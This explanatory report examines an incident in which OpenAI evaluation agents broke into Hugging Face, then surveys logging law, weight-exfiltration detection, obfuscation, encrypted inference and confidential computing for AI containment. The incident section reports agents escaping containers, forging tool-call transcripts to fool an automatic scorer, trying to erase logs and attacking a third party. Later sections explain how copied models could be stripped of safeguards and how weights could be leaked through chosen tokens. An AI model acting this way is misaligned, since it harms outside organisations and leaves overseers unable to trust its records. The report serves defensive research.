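In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation called ExploitGym. The investigation of the break-in is an unusually well-documented attempt to work out from records what a large group of AI agents had done. The incident wasn't a case of self-replication, because the agents broke in to get help with their test, not to copy their weights elsewhere.

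Hugging Face published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) on 16 July, before anyone had publicly connected the attack with OpenAI. Hugging Face used AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried commercial models, but their safety filters blocked requests that contained real attack commands, so it ran GLM-5.2 on its own machines. From the records it could work out the sequence of events and which credentials were affected, but not which model had driven the attack.

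The evidence included the attacker's own logs. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's later timeline. According to that timeline, the agent had taken over a sandbox on another company's cloud service and used it as a base. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face retrieved some of the agent's logs from the sandbox and matched them with records from its own platform. It reconstructed about 17,600 actions the agent took between 9 and 13 July and deciphered most of the commands the agent had encrypted. The true number may be higher because Hugging Face recovered only some of the logs.

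HiddenLayer, a security company, found more material in two public repositories that the agent had used to pass data back and forth. It catalogued 547 objects there and retrieved 510, including tools, command output and stolen files. The material was also confusing. SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, notes that Hugging Face's responders had to work through events mixed with agents' monologues and benchmark code that resembled malicious software.

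Identifying the culprit required records from a second organisation. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files from an outside account that its agents had used for storage. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of the credentials after its own investigation. It had also found the same outside account and the name of an OpenAI server. The match was convincing without a hash chain because the two companies had collected their evidence separately.

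OpenAI had received warnings much earlier. On 27 June a monitoring tool reported that something was scanning the internal network, and responders traced this to an ExploitGym evaluation whose agents were using a package server, Artifactory, as an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. On 5 July, after the server had failed, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed the evaluations on 7 July. The agents compromised Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, and the alert that led OpenAI to discover its own part in the attack came on 19 July. So the company had records of the danger before the attack, but the people who could have acted on them didn't recognise what they meant. OpenAI estimates in retrospect that its current monitor, which reads agents' written reasoning,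 would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, received the fullest records. Its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 transcripts, which include the agents' reasoning, and about 1.2 million entries from the message board. The investigators worked out from these that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack.

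The transcripts also changed the explanation of the attack. Hugging Face had inferred from the agent's actions that it wanted to steal the test solutions. METR concluded from the reasoning in the transcripts that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Many of them had impossible tasks. An accurate list of actions would not have shown which motive the agents had, because either could lead an agent to search the same private datasets.

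The agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts, so they looked for ways to falsify them. They eventually broke out of their container and replaced part of the system that carried out tool calls, so that the transcript would show one command while a different one ran. In one test, an agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". METR found clear evidence of such forgeries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The forgeries it noticed were small tests, and the transcripts showed the steps for setting them up. But its automated search missed several known cases, and METR can't rule out more sophisticated forgeries.

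OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate tool records affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. METR, which hadn't read OpenAI's report before publishing its own, found altered outputs in the transcripts that OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI may be referring to different records, but METR's specific example shows that at least some of the stored transcripts contained false outputs. A hash chain over those transcripts would have protected the false outputs from later changes without revealing that they were false.

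Some encouraging evidence supports keeping the logger out of reach. Several agents realised that they could edit or delete log files inside their containers, but correctly concluded that these weren't the records that mattered. Others tried to make their containers reset, which would have wiped recent activity from the real transcript. METR saw no sign that they succeeded by 13 July, though a successful reset might have erased the evidence that it happened. METR's data was also missing a small fraction of the agents' activity.

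Complete records would also have been hard to review. Help Net Security calculates that examining Hugging Face's 17,600 actions, at one action per minute, would take a person 12 days without a break. METR had far more text and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. It used about $400,000 worth of free credits from OpenAI.

### What European law requires

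Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act requires *high-risk* AI systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants, to be technically able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The recorded events must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor how the system works in practice. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26 sets the same minimum for a business or public body that uses the system. Other laws may set a different period.

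None of the three logging articles mentions hashes, signatures, witnesses or any other form of tamper evidence. An ordinary text file could meet Article 12 if it recorded the right events. Article 15 separately requires an appropriate level of cybersecurity, which may give a provider a reason to protect its logs, but it doesn't prescribe a method. The hash chains in the two Internet-Drafts therefore go beyond what the logging articles require.

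Sharif's date for the logging duties to take effect, 2 August 2026, was already out of date when the revised draft appeared. An amending law that came into force on 27 July postponed the high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now take effect on 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

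The law would do little about a stolen copy. Articles 19 and 26 apply to logs that the provider or the user controls, and the developer doesn't control a log on a thief's computer. Our purchasing agent probably isn't a high-risk system to begin with.

### Can a log record a copy?

The best time to record a copy is while it is being made. To take the weights, a person or an AI has to read large files, obtain a key if the files are encrypted, and move the data to another machine. Each step can leave a record outside the AI's control.

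| Event | Record that could show it | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Someone reads the weight files | Access log of the storage server | Whether they kept a copy |
| A key server releases the key to encrypted weights | Log of the key server | What happens to the weights after decryption |
| An unusual amount of data leaves the network | Traffic log at the network boundary | What the data contains, if it is encrypted |
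| Weights leave slowly, hidden in ordinary answers | Stored answers that a second machine recomputes | Leaks too small to detect |
| The copy starts elsewhere | None in the developer's systems | Where it is and what it does |
| The original stops | An alarm for missing status messages | Whether there is a copy |

The record of a released key can be particularly reliable, because the designer can make the key server wait to release the key until the log has accepted an entry about the request and a witness has signed the new root. Nobody can then obtain the key from that server without leaving a record, unless they first break into the server. Controlling what the receiving machine does with the decrypted weights requires separate protections, such as a trusted execution environment, which is a sealed-off area of the machine's processor.

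A large, sudden transfer is easy to notice, as O'Reilly argued, but a patient attacker could send the weights in very small pieces. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) considers an attacker who controls the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in its normal responses. A language model usually has several plausible options for the next token, and the software picks one at random. The attacker can instead use a secret code to choose the token. If one token stands for 0 and another for 1, each choice carries one bit of the weights, and the text still looks normal.

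The defence is to store the responses and recompute them on a trusted machine, using the same weights, the same prompt and the random numbers that the first server should have used. The machine can then check whether the model would have produced the same tokens. Even an uncompromised server won't match perfectly, because small rounding differences between processors occasionally change a token. Rinberg and colleagues therefore estimate how much variation is normal and flag responses that fall outside it. They tested the method on open-weight models with 3 billion to 30 billion parameters. On a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, it reduced the information an attacker could send out to less than 0.5% of what was otherwise possible, so the theft would take more than 200 times as long. The false-positive rate was 0.01%.

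The 65-gigabyte gpt-oss file contains 520 billion bits. If an attacker hid one bit in each token and the service produced a million tokens per second, leaking the whole file would take roughly six days. At one two-hundredth of that speed, it would take more than three years. The assumptions are ours, and the result from the Qwen model may not carry over to gpt-oss. *Anytime-valid* tests would suit a monitor watching for such a slow leak, because they let it check the evidence after every response without raising its overall rate of false alarms. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (2026) applies them to this problem.

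Recomputation requires the trusted machine to hold the weights too, which creates one more place from which someone could steal them. It also checks only the model's answers, so an attacker can avoid the check by finding another way out of the network, as OpenAI's agents did through the package server.

A *heartbeat*, a regular message that confirms a system is still running, can't reveal a copy that has started elsewhere. An alarm goes off when the messages stop, which happens if the original crashes, loses its connection or is switched off. When a second instance starts, the original keeps sending its messages on time. If an AI moved to another machine and deleted itself from the first, the alarm would go off, but only after the AI had left.

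A log could directly reveal a second instance in one situation, when the copy includes the logging software and its current key and keeps reporting to the same witness. The witness will eventually receive two different entries numbered 1,001. Both will have valid tags and follow the same entry 1,000, which shows that somebody has duplicated the logger. But anyone who wants to hide a copy can switch off its reporting, so the check is more likely to catch an administrator who has restored a backup and forgotten that the original is still running.

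## Can a program be written so that every copy keeps its safeguards?

Software alone can't force every copy of an ordinary program to keep its safeguards, because whoever controls the machine can edit the program. Cryptography can make the editing harder, or leave the copier with nothing useful to edit. If a model's weights stay encrypted while it runs, a copier without the key gets no readable output, but the model runs at least about a thousand times slower. Enforcing an expiry date or a maximum number of runs is a separate problem, because a copier can get around either limit without editing the program.

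### The omission argument

To see the argument against built-in safeguards, suppose the developer of our purchasing agent writes the spending limit into the program, and somebody copies the program to their own machine.

1. The copier can read everything on that machine, including the program while it runs.
2. The copier can work out which part of the program is the spending limit.
3. The copier can change the program and run the changed version.
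4. The rest of the program works without the limit.

Someone who copies the model can remove its safeguards without understanding how it works, because the billions of weights can stay as they are. An AI that has copied itself to a machine it controls can do the same.

A stronger cryptographic check doesn't help if the copier can delete it. Cheng, Contente and colleagues (2024), in *OML*, give an example in which a model M answers an input x only if it comes with a permit p, which is the owner's digital signature for that input:

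- If p is a valid signature for x, the program outputs M(x).
- Otherwise, it outputs nothing.

The copier can't forge the signature, but they can find the line that checks it, delete that line and use M directly.

The argument fails if any of its premises is false. Encryption or a shielded processor might stop the copier from reading the program. *Obfuscation*, rewriting a program so that it still works but is very hard to understand, might stop them from finding the safeguard. The owner could also make the program depend on something the copier doesn't have. Stopping the copier from changing the program is harder, because a file is only data and the copier's machine will run whatever version they give it.

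### Hiding the safeguard in the program

Ordinary obfuscation tools rename variables, add misleading branches and scramble the order of the code. Cheng and colleagues describe a form of obfuscation for neural networks. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which outputs max(x, 0), turning negative numbers into zero. The obfuscated network uses max(x, 1 − v) instead, where v is 1 if the permit is valid and 0 if it isn't. The function works as usual with a valid permit, but without one its output is always at least 1, and the errors spread through the network.

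The check now affects the calculation in many places, so deleting one line at the start no longer disables it. But a copier who recognises the trick can set v to 1 everywhere. Cheng and colleagues accept that a dedicated team will eventually break this kind of obfuscation.

Cryptographers have looked for a guarantee that doesn't depend on the copier's patience. Ideally, an obfuscated program would be a *virtual black box*. Having its code would be no more useful than having a sealed box that accepts inputs and returns outputs. Barak, Goldreich and colleagues (2010), in *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs*, a paper they first presented in 2001, make this precise. An obfuscator O has the property if, for every efficient attacker A, there is an efficient simulator S such that for every program C

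|Pr[A(O(C)) = 1] − Pr[S^C(1^|C|) = 1]| ≤ α(|C|)

The attacker A has the obfuscated code. The simulator S knows only the size of C, written |C|, and can send inputs to C and see the outputs. Each tries to answer some yes-or-no question about the program. The term α becomes negligible as programs get larger, so the code doesn't help A answer any such question noticeably more often than S can without it.

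A virtual black box would defeat the omission argument. If a sealed purchasing agent returns nothing without a permit, a copier without permits would get nothing useful from its code either.

Barak and colleagues proved that no obfuscator can rewrite every program so that its code reveals nothing more than running it would. Their proof starts with two programs and two long random strings, a and b.

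- Program C outputs b if its input is a. For every other input it outputs zeros.
- Program D takes another program as its input, runs that program on a, and outputs 1 if the result is b. Otherwise it outputs 0.

Someone who can only send inputs to the two programs would have to guess a. If a has 128 bits, each guess has a 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, so they can't tell C from a program Z that outputs zeros for every input. But someone with the obfuscated code of both programs can give C to D as an input. D then outputs 1, whereas it would almost certainly output 0 if given Z. This works however thoroughly the obfuscator has scrambled the code, because the scrambled C must still turn a into b.

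Barak and colleagues then combined the two programs into one and, with some further work, constructed programs whose complete source code anyone can recover from any working version, even though someone who can only choose inputs and see outputs learns almost nothing. Under widely accepted assumptions, the result holds even for circuits with a small, fixed number of layers of threshold units, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Simple neural networks consist of similar units, so restricting the obfuscator to shallow networks wouldn't avoid the problem.

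The result rules out an obfuscator that works on every program, but not a good obfuscator for one particular program. Barak and colleagues call their counterexample "somewhat contrived", and there is no obvious reason for a purchasing agent to contain anything like it. They also point out that programs could still be unintelligible in some weaker sense, and propose two definitions for future work.

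### What indistinguishability obfuscation offers

One of those definitions has become central to cryptography. An *indistinguishability obfuscator*, or iO, scrambles programs so that if two of them are the same size and give the same output for every input, nobody can efficiently tell which one a scrambled version came from. For instance, one program might calculate (a + b)² and the other a² + 2ab + b². The obfuscated code wouldn't reveal which formula the programmer had used.

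It is less clear how this helps preserve a safeguard. The definition covers only different ways of writing the same agent with the same spending limit. It does not cover a comparison between an agent with the limit and one without it, because the two behave differently.

Cheng and colleagues nevertheless state as a theorem that iO would be enough to build a model that needs a permit. They are right that a copier who gets a useful answer from the intact program without permission must have forged a signature. Their argument that the copier can't remove the check is weaker. They compare two versions of the program, one with a separate check and one with the check tangled into the model. After obfuscation the two are indistinguishable, so a method that removes the check from one must also work on the other. Cheng and colleagues treat this as a contradiction because the tangled version is supposed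 to hide the check, but they don't prove that it does, so the method could work on both.

Barak and colleagues prove that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator (iO) is at least as good as any other obfuscator, if the programmer first pads the program to the length of the other obfuscator's output. So if somebody finds a way to hide a permit check in a language model, iO will hide it too. Nobody yet knows whether such a way exists.

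### What it costs

For many years, nobody knew how to build iO from assumptions that cryptographers trusted. *Indistinguishability Obfuscation from Well-Founded Assumptions* (Jain, Lin and Sahai, 2020) showed how to do it from four established ones. The construction is extremely slow. Sahai told Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, that the overhead was too high for an estimate to be practical. For comparison, the magazine cites a 2016 test based on older techniques that cryptographers now consider insecure. The test program simply gave zero for every 80-bit input except one, yet it used more than 10 gigabytes of memory and took three minutes to run.

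Obfuscated programs can also be very large. *A quantum algorithm for one-shot signatures* (2026) reviews the theoretical estimates. In one early line of constructions, the size of the obfuscated program grew roughly as the eleventh power of the original's. Later improvements reduced this to the fifth power, which, ignoring constant factors, still turns a formula with 1,000 operations into one with about 10^15. Newer methods produce programs about twice the size of the original, plus a term that depends on the input length and the desired security, among other things.

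In 2025, Jain, Jin and colleagues studied programs whose description is mostly public. For such programs, the size of the obfuscated version has to grow only with the size of the secret part. This helps if the secret is a short key in a long program, but a stolen model's secret is its weights, which make up almost the whole file. Publishing the weights would make the obfuscated version smaller but leave little to protect.

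The most ambitious attempt to make iO practical comes from a project that the Ethereum Foundation supports. In *Diamond iO*, Suegami, Bottazzi and Park (2025) replace a particularly slow step with matrix multiplications. In the version revised in June 2026, they estimate that this makes the step at least 2^118 times faster, so that it takes less than 10^−31 percent of the total running time. The rest of the evaluation is still very slow. If the improved step took one nanosecond, the whole evaluation would take more than 10^24 seconds, or about 30 million billion years. Suegami and colleagues write that iO "remains far from practical". Their security proof also relies on a new mathematical assumption, which other cryptographers have had little time to attack.

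The working software did less than the theory. According to *Diamond iO*, Suegami's (2025) slides about the implementation, the software supported only linear operations on encrypted data and hid a key inside the program rather than the whole program. PSE's *Machina iO*, the project's roadmap, sets the third quarter of 2026 as the target for obfuscating a program with at least 64 bits of input. Sixty-four bits can hold eight letters of ordinary text, while the purchasing agent would need to read whole invoices.

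### A program with ten runs

Even perfect obfuscation would leave another gap. Suppose a company sells the purchasing agent as a program that may run ten times, and suppose it really is a virtual black box. The program stores the number of remaining runs in an encrypted and signed file, which only the program can read or change. The copier proceeds as follows:

1. Before the first run, they save the program and its file. The hidden counter stands at 10.
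2. They run the program ten times. The counter reaches 0, and the program refuses to run again.
3. They restore the saved files, and the counter is back at 10.

The old file is still valid because the program itself wrote it, so the copier hasn't had to read the counter, forge a signature or edit the program. Virtual machine software offers such *snapshots* as a standard feature, so the attack takes no special skill.

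Moving the counter into the obfuscated code doesn't help. We can describe any program of this kind as a function F that takes a state and an input, and returns a new state and an output:

F(state, input) = (new state, output)

A copier who keeps the first state, s(0), can calculate F(s(0), x) for as many inputs x as they like, and each calculation is a legitimate first run. Obfuscation hides how F works, but F must give the right answer on a first run, and nothing in the files shows that the copier has run it before.

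Copying multiplies the remaining runs in the same way. If an agent copies itself after four of its ten runs, each instance has six left. A hundred such instances would have 600 runs left in total.

An expiry date has a similar weakness. If the program reads the date from the machine's clock, the copier can set the clock back. The program could instead ask a distant server for the time and check the server's signature, but the copier could save the signed reply and replay it later. The usual defence against replays is to send a fresh random number with each request and accept only a reply that contains it. But the program gets its random numbers from the machine, so the copier can supply the same number as last time, and the saved reply will match.

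Whoever copies the program can also defeat a built-in log. If the program writes entries to a local file, the copier can restore an earlier version of that file. If it sends them over a network, the copier can block the connection.

The program can require a signed receipt from the log server before it continues. With perfect obfuscation, this would work if each receipt were valid for only one input. The copier could reuse an old receipt to repeat an old request, but a new invoice would require a new receipt, which only the server can sign. Similarly, a permit server can sign ten permits and then stop. Restoring a snapshot on the copier's machine doesn't change the count on the server.

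So a reliable limit needs something outside the copied files that keeps track of past runs. A server can do this if the copy can't run without a response from it. A program that has to work offline needs a physical object that the copier can't duplicate or reset.

### Objects that a copier can't duplicate

Goldreich and Ostrovsky described the general design in *Software Protection and Simulation on Oblivious RAMs* (1996). Their processor keeps a secret key in a small shielded area, and the program is stored encrypted in ordinary memory. The processor fetches a piece of the program, decrypts and executes it inside the shielded area, and encrypts the result before writing it back. Someone who copies the memory gets only ciphertext, because the key never leaves the processor.

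The order in which a processor visits memory addresses can still reveal what a program is doing. If the purchasing agent reads one area of memory for small invoices and another for large ones, an observer can tell which kind it is handling without decrypting anything. Goldreich and Ostrovsky showed how to hide this pattern by continually rearranging the memory. The slowdown grows only as a power of the logarithm of the running time, which is modest in theory.

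Enforcing the ten-run limit requires keeping the counter in the shielded area as well, because encrypting a counter in ordinary memory would not make it any harder to restore. In *HOP*, Nayak, Fletcher and colleagues (2017) later combined secure hardware with obfuscation and proved that general programs could be given a strong form of security that software alone can't achieve. Trusted execution environments in modern processors take a similar approach.

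In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum used much simpler hardware. They assumed a memory device that holds two keys and releases only one of them. Reading either key makes the other permanently unreadable. A program that runs on one input then works like this:

1. The developer converts the program into a *garbled circuit*, a scrambled version that needs one key for each bit of the input.
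2. For each input bit, a memory device holds one key for the value 0 and another for the value 1.
3. The user chooses an input, reads the matching keys and runs the circuit.

The user can't try a second input, because the other keys are gone. They can copy the circuit, but every copy needs the same keys and can only repeat the first answer. A program that can run ten times needs ten garbled circuits and ten sets of keys. A snapshot doesn't help the user, because it can't restore the memory devices.

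This would take a lot of resources for a language model. If the model has a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, each token takes 18 bits to specify, so a 1,000-token prompt needs 18,000 pairs of keys. The circuit is a bigger problem, because efficient garbled circuits take up roughly 32 bytes per gate. Even with one gate per parameter, which is unrealistically low, the circuit for the larger gpt-oss model would fill 3.7 terabytes, and the user could run it only once, to get a single token.

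Aaronson's *Quantum Copy-Protection and Quantum Money* (2009) relies on physics instead of a shielded device. Nobody can make an exact copy of an unknown quantum state, so Aaronson proposed encoding a program in a quantum state that lets its holder run the program repeatedly but not produce a second working version. This can't protect a program whose behaviour the holder can work out completely from its outputs, because the holder could write a new one. *How to Copy-Protect Malleable-Puncturable Cryptographic Functionalities Under Arbitrary Challenge Distributions* (2025) focuses on cryptographic functions and uses iO as one of its tools.

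Quantum copy-protection doesn't apply to ordinary model files, because weights are numbers that any computer can copy exactly. A developer would have to turn the whole model into a protected quantum state, and users would need a quantum computer to run it. Even then, a thief could take the state itself. The owner would know that only one working version existed, but would no longer have it.

### Running a model on encrypted weights

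*Fully homomorphic encryption* removes the need to keep readable weights in a running server's memory. It lets a computer add and multiply encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, the computer can produce encrypted versions of 7 and 12 from encrypted versions of 3 and 4.

Neural networks consist largely of additions and multiplications, and programmers can approximate most of the other operations with these two. A developer can therefore encrypt all the weights and let an untrusted machine run the model. The output is encrypted too, and only the holder of the secret key can read it. A thief who copies everything on the machine, even while the model is running, gets no readable weights.

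In a 2010 LessWrong post, *Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, Paul Christiano proposed containing a possibly hostile AI by running it entirely on encrypted data. The AI could then affect the outside world only through outputs that the keyholder chose to decrypt. Andrew Trask's tutorial *Building Safe A.I.* (2017) demonstrated the idea with a small neural network. Trask pointed out that the owner could give the encrypted network to others and keep the key, then decide whether to decrypt the whole network or only individual predictions.

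For the purchasing agent, this would be a required secret in the strict sense. If the agent copied itself to another machine, the copy could still calculate, but its commands to the payment tool would come out as ciphertext, which it couldn't use unless the keyholder decrypted it. The keyholder could also limit the agent to ten runs or record every request, and restoring the agent from a snapshot wouldn't reset the keyholder's records.

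Before decrypting anything, the keyholder needs proof that the ciphertext is the result of running the model on a permitted input. Otherwise, a copier could send a piece of the encrypted weights, claim that it is the model's answer to a permitted question, and get that piece of the model decrypted. The copier could then repeat this with other pieces. Cheng and colleagues list this proof as optional in their version, but omitting it seriously weakens the protection.

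Speed is the main obstacle. Cheng and colleagues (2024) put the slowdown at a factor of 1,000 to 100,000 for many workloads and concluded that the method wasn't feasible for full-scale language models. *OML*, a set of slides by Cheng (2025), gives about 1,000 for the best available software. These are general figures, and the slowdown for a particular language model depends on its design and the hardware. If a model normally produces 50 tokens per second, a 500-token answer takes ten seconds. At a slowdown of 1,000 it would take almost three hours, and at 100,000 more than 11 days.

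Some encryption schemes also work only with whole numbers, so the developer has to round the weights, which may make the model less accurate. The encryption hides the weights but not the architecture, though this matters less for theft because the weights are the expensive part.

### A model that needs permission

The permit example at the start of this section comes from a broader proposal called OML, short for "open-access, monetizable and loyal". Cheng and colleagues want to let anyone download a model and run it on their own machine, while the owner still decides who may use it. According to Cheng, the proposal began in 2024 as a white paper for Sentient, a start-up that combines AI with cryptocurrency.

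In the formal definition, the user calculates a short value h(x) from the input x, for instance a hash, and sends it to the owner. If the owner agrees, they use their secret key to create a permit p(x) that is valid only for that input. The protected model then has to meet three conditions:

- *Fidelity*: with a valid permit, its output differs from the original model's output by at most a small amount, ε(utility).
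- *Protection*: without one, its output differs by more than a larger amount, ε(robust).
- *Overhead*: it takes at most 1 + ε(overhead) times as much computation as the original.

The copier may inspect and change every part of the model and buy a limited number of permits. The scheme is secure if the copier still can't forge a permit for a new input or build a version that works without permits.

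This definition of "loyal" is weaker than the word implies. An owner who receives only a hash of the input can count requests and charge for them, but can't tell what they are about. Cheng and colleagues say that permits would let the owner enforce safety rules before the model answers, but to refuse a fraudulent payment, the owner would have to see the invoice. The user would then lose some of the privacy that running the model locally is meant to provide.

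Cheng and colleagues compare several ways to build such a model.

| Method | What enforces the permit | Extra computation | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software obfuscation | Code that is hard to understand | Almost none | A skilled copier can undo it |
| Trusted execution environment | A protected area of the processor | Moderate | The owner has to trust the hardware |
| Homomorphic encryption | The key needed to read the output | 1,000 to 100,000 times | Too slow for large language models |
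| Hybrid | Encryption or hardware for some layers, obfuscation for the rest | Depends on the protected layers | A copier may be able to replace those layers |
| OML 1.0 | Nothing; the owner looks for misuse afterwards | Almost none | The copy works without a permit |

The hybrid lets the owner protect a few important layers without slowing down the rest. Cheng and colleagues argue that a copier would have to buy many answers to reconstruct the missing layers, so the owner can make theft expensive by raising the price per answer. But a copier needs a model that works well, not an exact replica, and might train replacement layers on public text and buy few answers or none.

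Permitted answers create a problem for every method in the table. Someone who collects enough of them can train a new model to imitate the old one, and the new model will have no permit check at all. Cheng and colleagues calculate how many random examples are enough in principle:

N ≥ C × (d + log(1/δ)) / ε²

Here d measures how complex the type of model is, ε is the average error the copier will accept, δ is the chance of failure and C is a constant. Halving the acceptable error quadruples the number of examples. The owner has to keep each copier well below this number, but that doesn't guarantee safety, because a copier who chooses questions cleverly or starts from a good public model may need far fewer. The formula also leaves out the cost of training, which could be prohibitive for a large model.

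Cheng and colleagues built and tested only one version, OML 1.0, which drops the requirement to get permission in advance. They trained secret question-and-answer pairs, called fingerprints, into a model with about 7 billion parameters. The model could hold around 1,000 of them with almost no loss of performance. A company that hosts the model signs a licence, puts down a deposit and promises to report every use. Inspectors then ask the secret questions through the company's public service. If the model gives the secret answer and the company hasn't reported the question, the company loses its deposit.

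If a company hides 10% of its use, 50 secret questions will expose it with a probability of 1 − 0.9^50, or about 99.5%. This may work well for a business that has signed a licence and wants to keep its deposit, but a thief has no licence or deposit to lose. Cheng acknowledges that the method misses private use, can't withdraw access once somebody has the weights, and may increase safety risks because it acts only after the event. OML 1.0 is monetizable but not loyal, as the original proposal defines those terms.

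### What software alone can guarantee

Software alone can keep a copied model secret. As long as the encryption holds and the key is stored elsewhere, the copy produces only ciphertext, no matter who runs it. Software could also make a copy require permission for each new input, if obfuscation becomes fast enough for language models and somebody proves that it can hide a permit check. Neither method protects a model once a copier has the readable weights, because the copier can write a new program that runs those weights without the safeguards.

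Software alone can't guarantee that a copy will stop after ten runs, expire on a certain date or keep a record of its actions. Such a guarantee requires a server or device that the copier can't reset and that the copy needs in order to work.

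## Can model weights be tied to particular hardware?

A developer can tie a model's weights to particular hardware by encrypting them and making the key available only to that hardware. On current data-centre chips, a well-configured model then runs only a few percent slower. Homomorphic encryption slows a model far more, but tying the weights to hardware requires the developer to trust the chip to keep the decrypted weights from the machine's owner.

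### From the encrypted file to the running model

*Confidential inference* means running a model in a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that the machine's owner and operating system can't normally read or alter. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) sets out a reference design. If the company with the purchasing agent ran it on a rented server, the design would work roughly like this:

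1. The company encrypts the weights and puts the file in ordinary cloud storage. The key stays in a *key service*, a separate system that releases keys only under set conditions.
2. The server's operator starts a loading program inside the protected area. The program contains no secrets, so anyone may read it.
3. The processor computes a hash of the program. The program creates a temporary pair of keys and keeps the private one inside the protected area.
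4. The processor signs a statement that contains the program's hash and the temporary public key. This is remote attestation.
5. The key service checks the signature, which it can trace back to the chip's manufacturer, and looks for the hash on a list of approved programs.
6. If both are in order, the key service encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.
7. The program decrypts the weights inside the protected area and starts answering requests.

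The temporary keys are necessary because all these messages pass through the operator's machine. The operator can see the key service's reply but can't decrypt it. They also can't substitute their own public key, because the processor's signature would no longer match.

Large models run on graphics processors, which are separate from the main processor, so the protected area has to include both. NVIDIA's H100 and later data-centre chips support this. The main processor sends them the weights in encrypted form, and they switch off debugging features that could reveal the contents of their memory. *Securing Machine Learning Models During Edge Inference* (2026), a short technical disclosure, proposes an accelerator that would decrypt the model on its own, using secrets inside the chip, so that the main processor never handles readable weights.

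### What a thief gets, and who must be trusted

Someone who steals the stored files gets encrypted data and a loading program that was already public. An AI that copied its own files would get the same, unless it could read the protected memory. The thief might still keep the files in case the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption years later.

Thieves could also take the files to another machine with a genuine protected processor and run the approved program there. If the key service accepts any such machine, it will release the key and the copy will work. To prevent this, the company can restrict the key to machines it knows. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every use of the key and, for especially risky models, keeping the key service offline except when the weights need decrypting. The log would also record when a copy started, which the company would have no record of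 after an ordinary theft.

The operator no longer has to be trusted with the weights, but several others do:

- **The chip makers.** Their processors must measure programs correctly and keep the signing keys secret. Anyone with a stolen signing key could forge the statement in step 4.
- **The people who write and build the loading program.** A bug could leak the weights, and a compromised build computer could insert code that isn't in the published source. One remedy is a *reproducible build*, in which several parties compile the same source code and check that they get the same program.
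- **Whoever controls the key service.** If an intruder takes over the company's administrator account with its cloud provider, they can find the encrypted weights, edit the rule for releasing the key and decrypt the file.

The company could run its own key service on its premises, which would protect it from a compromised cloud account. But building the service securely and checking attestation statements correctly are both difficult. A third option is to run the key service inside the protected area, so that the key never leaves it. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that RAND's two highest security levels effectively require this.

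Encryption also protects only the encrypted copy. If the company trained the model on ordinary servers and forgot to delete an unencrypted backup, a thief could take that instead.

### Filters and logs as conditions of running

Suppose the company builds the output filter, the spending limit and the logging code into the loading program, so that the processor hashes them too. If an operator deletes the filter, the hash changes and the key service does not release the key. The operator can still edit the program, which is a premise of the omission argument, but the edited program cannot decrypt the weights.

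Confidential inference can therefore turn an add-on safeguard into a condition of running the model. Pattern Labs and Anthropic focus on secrecy and don't propose this use, but it follows from releasing the key only to approved code. Adding a safeguard conflicts somewhat with their advice that the program should do only what inference requires, because every extra component may contain a bug, and a filter that was itself a language model would be a large component.

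The protected program can send data out only through the operator's machine, so the operator can still block the log. As before, the remedy is to have the program wait for a signed receipt from the log server before releasing each answer.

The company also can't take the weights back from a running machine once the program has decrypted them. But it could approve only a program that needs a new permit after every thousand answers and erases the weights if none arrives. An operator who deleted that check would lose access to the key when they next started the program.

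If the first version of the program had a weak filter, an operator can run that version as long as its hash is still on the approved list. The company therefore has to remove outdated programs from the list. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn of a similar attack using an old version with a security flaw.

The program controls only what happens inside it. If the purchasing agent issues a payment command and the operator has the bank credentials, the operator can change the amount before sending the command on, so the spending limit at the bank is still useful.

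### Deployments and speed

Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell forms of confidential computing. Google Cloud offers protected virtual machines with H100 graphics processors, according to *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026). In April 2025, Google and NVIDIA announced that customers would be able to run Gemini models on their own premises, on NVIDIA's Blackwell chips with confidential computing. The weights are then in a building that Google doesn't control, so they have to be protected from the customer as well as from outsiders.

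Confidential computing now slows language models only slightly. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) found that models on H100 chips lost 4–8% of their throughput, and less with larger batches and inputs. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) compared the same workloads with the protection on and off, on one machine with eight newer B200 chips.

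| Workload on B200 chips | Slowdown |
|---|---|
| Inference on one chip, with tuned software | Under 1% |
| Inference on four chips, with tuned software | About 1.5% |
| Inference on eight chips, with tuned software | About 3% |
| Inference on one chip, with standard software in an unfavourable mode | About 35–39% |
| Training on eight chips | 10–13% |

At 3%, an answer that normally takes ten seconds takes about 10.3.

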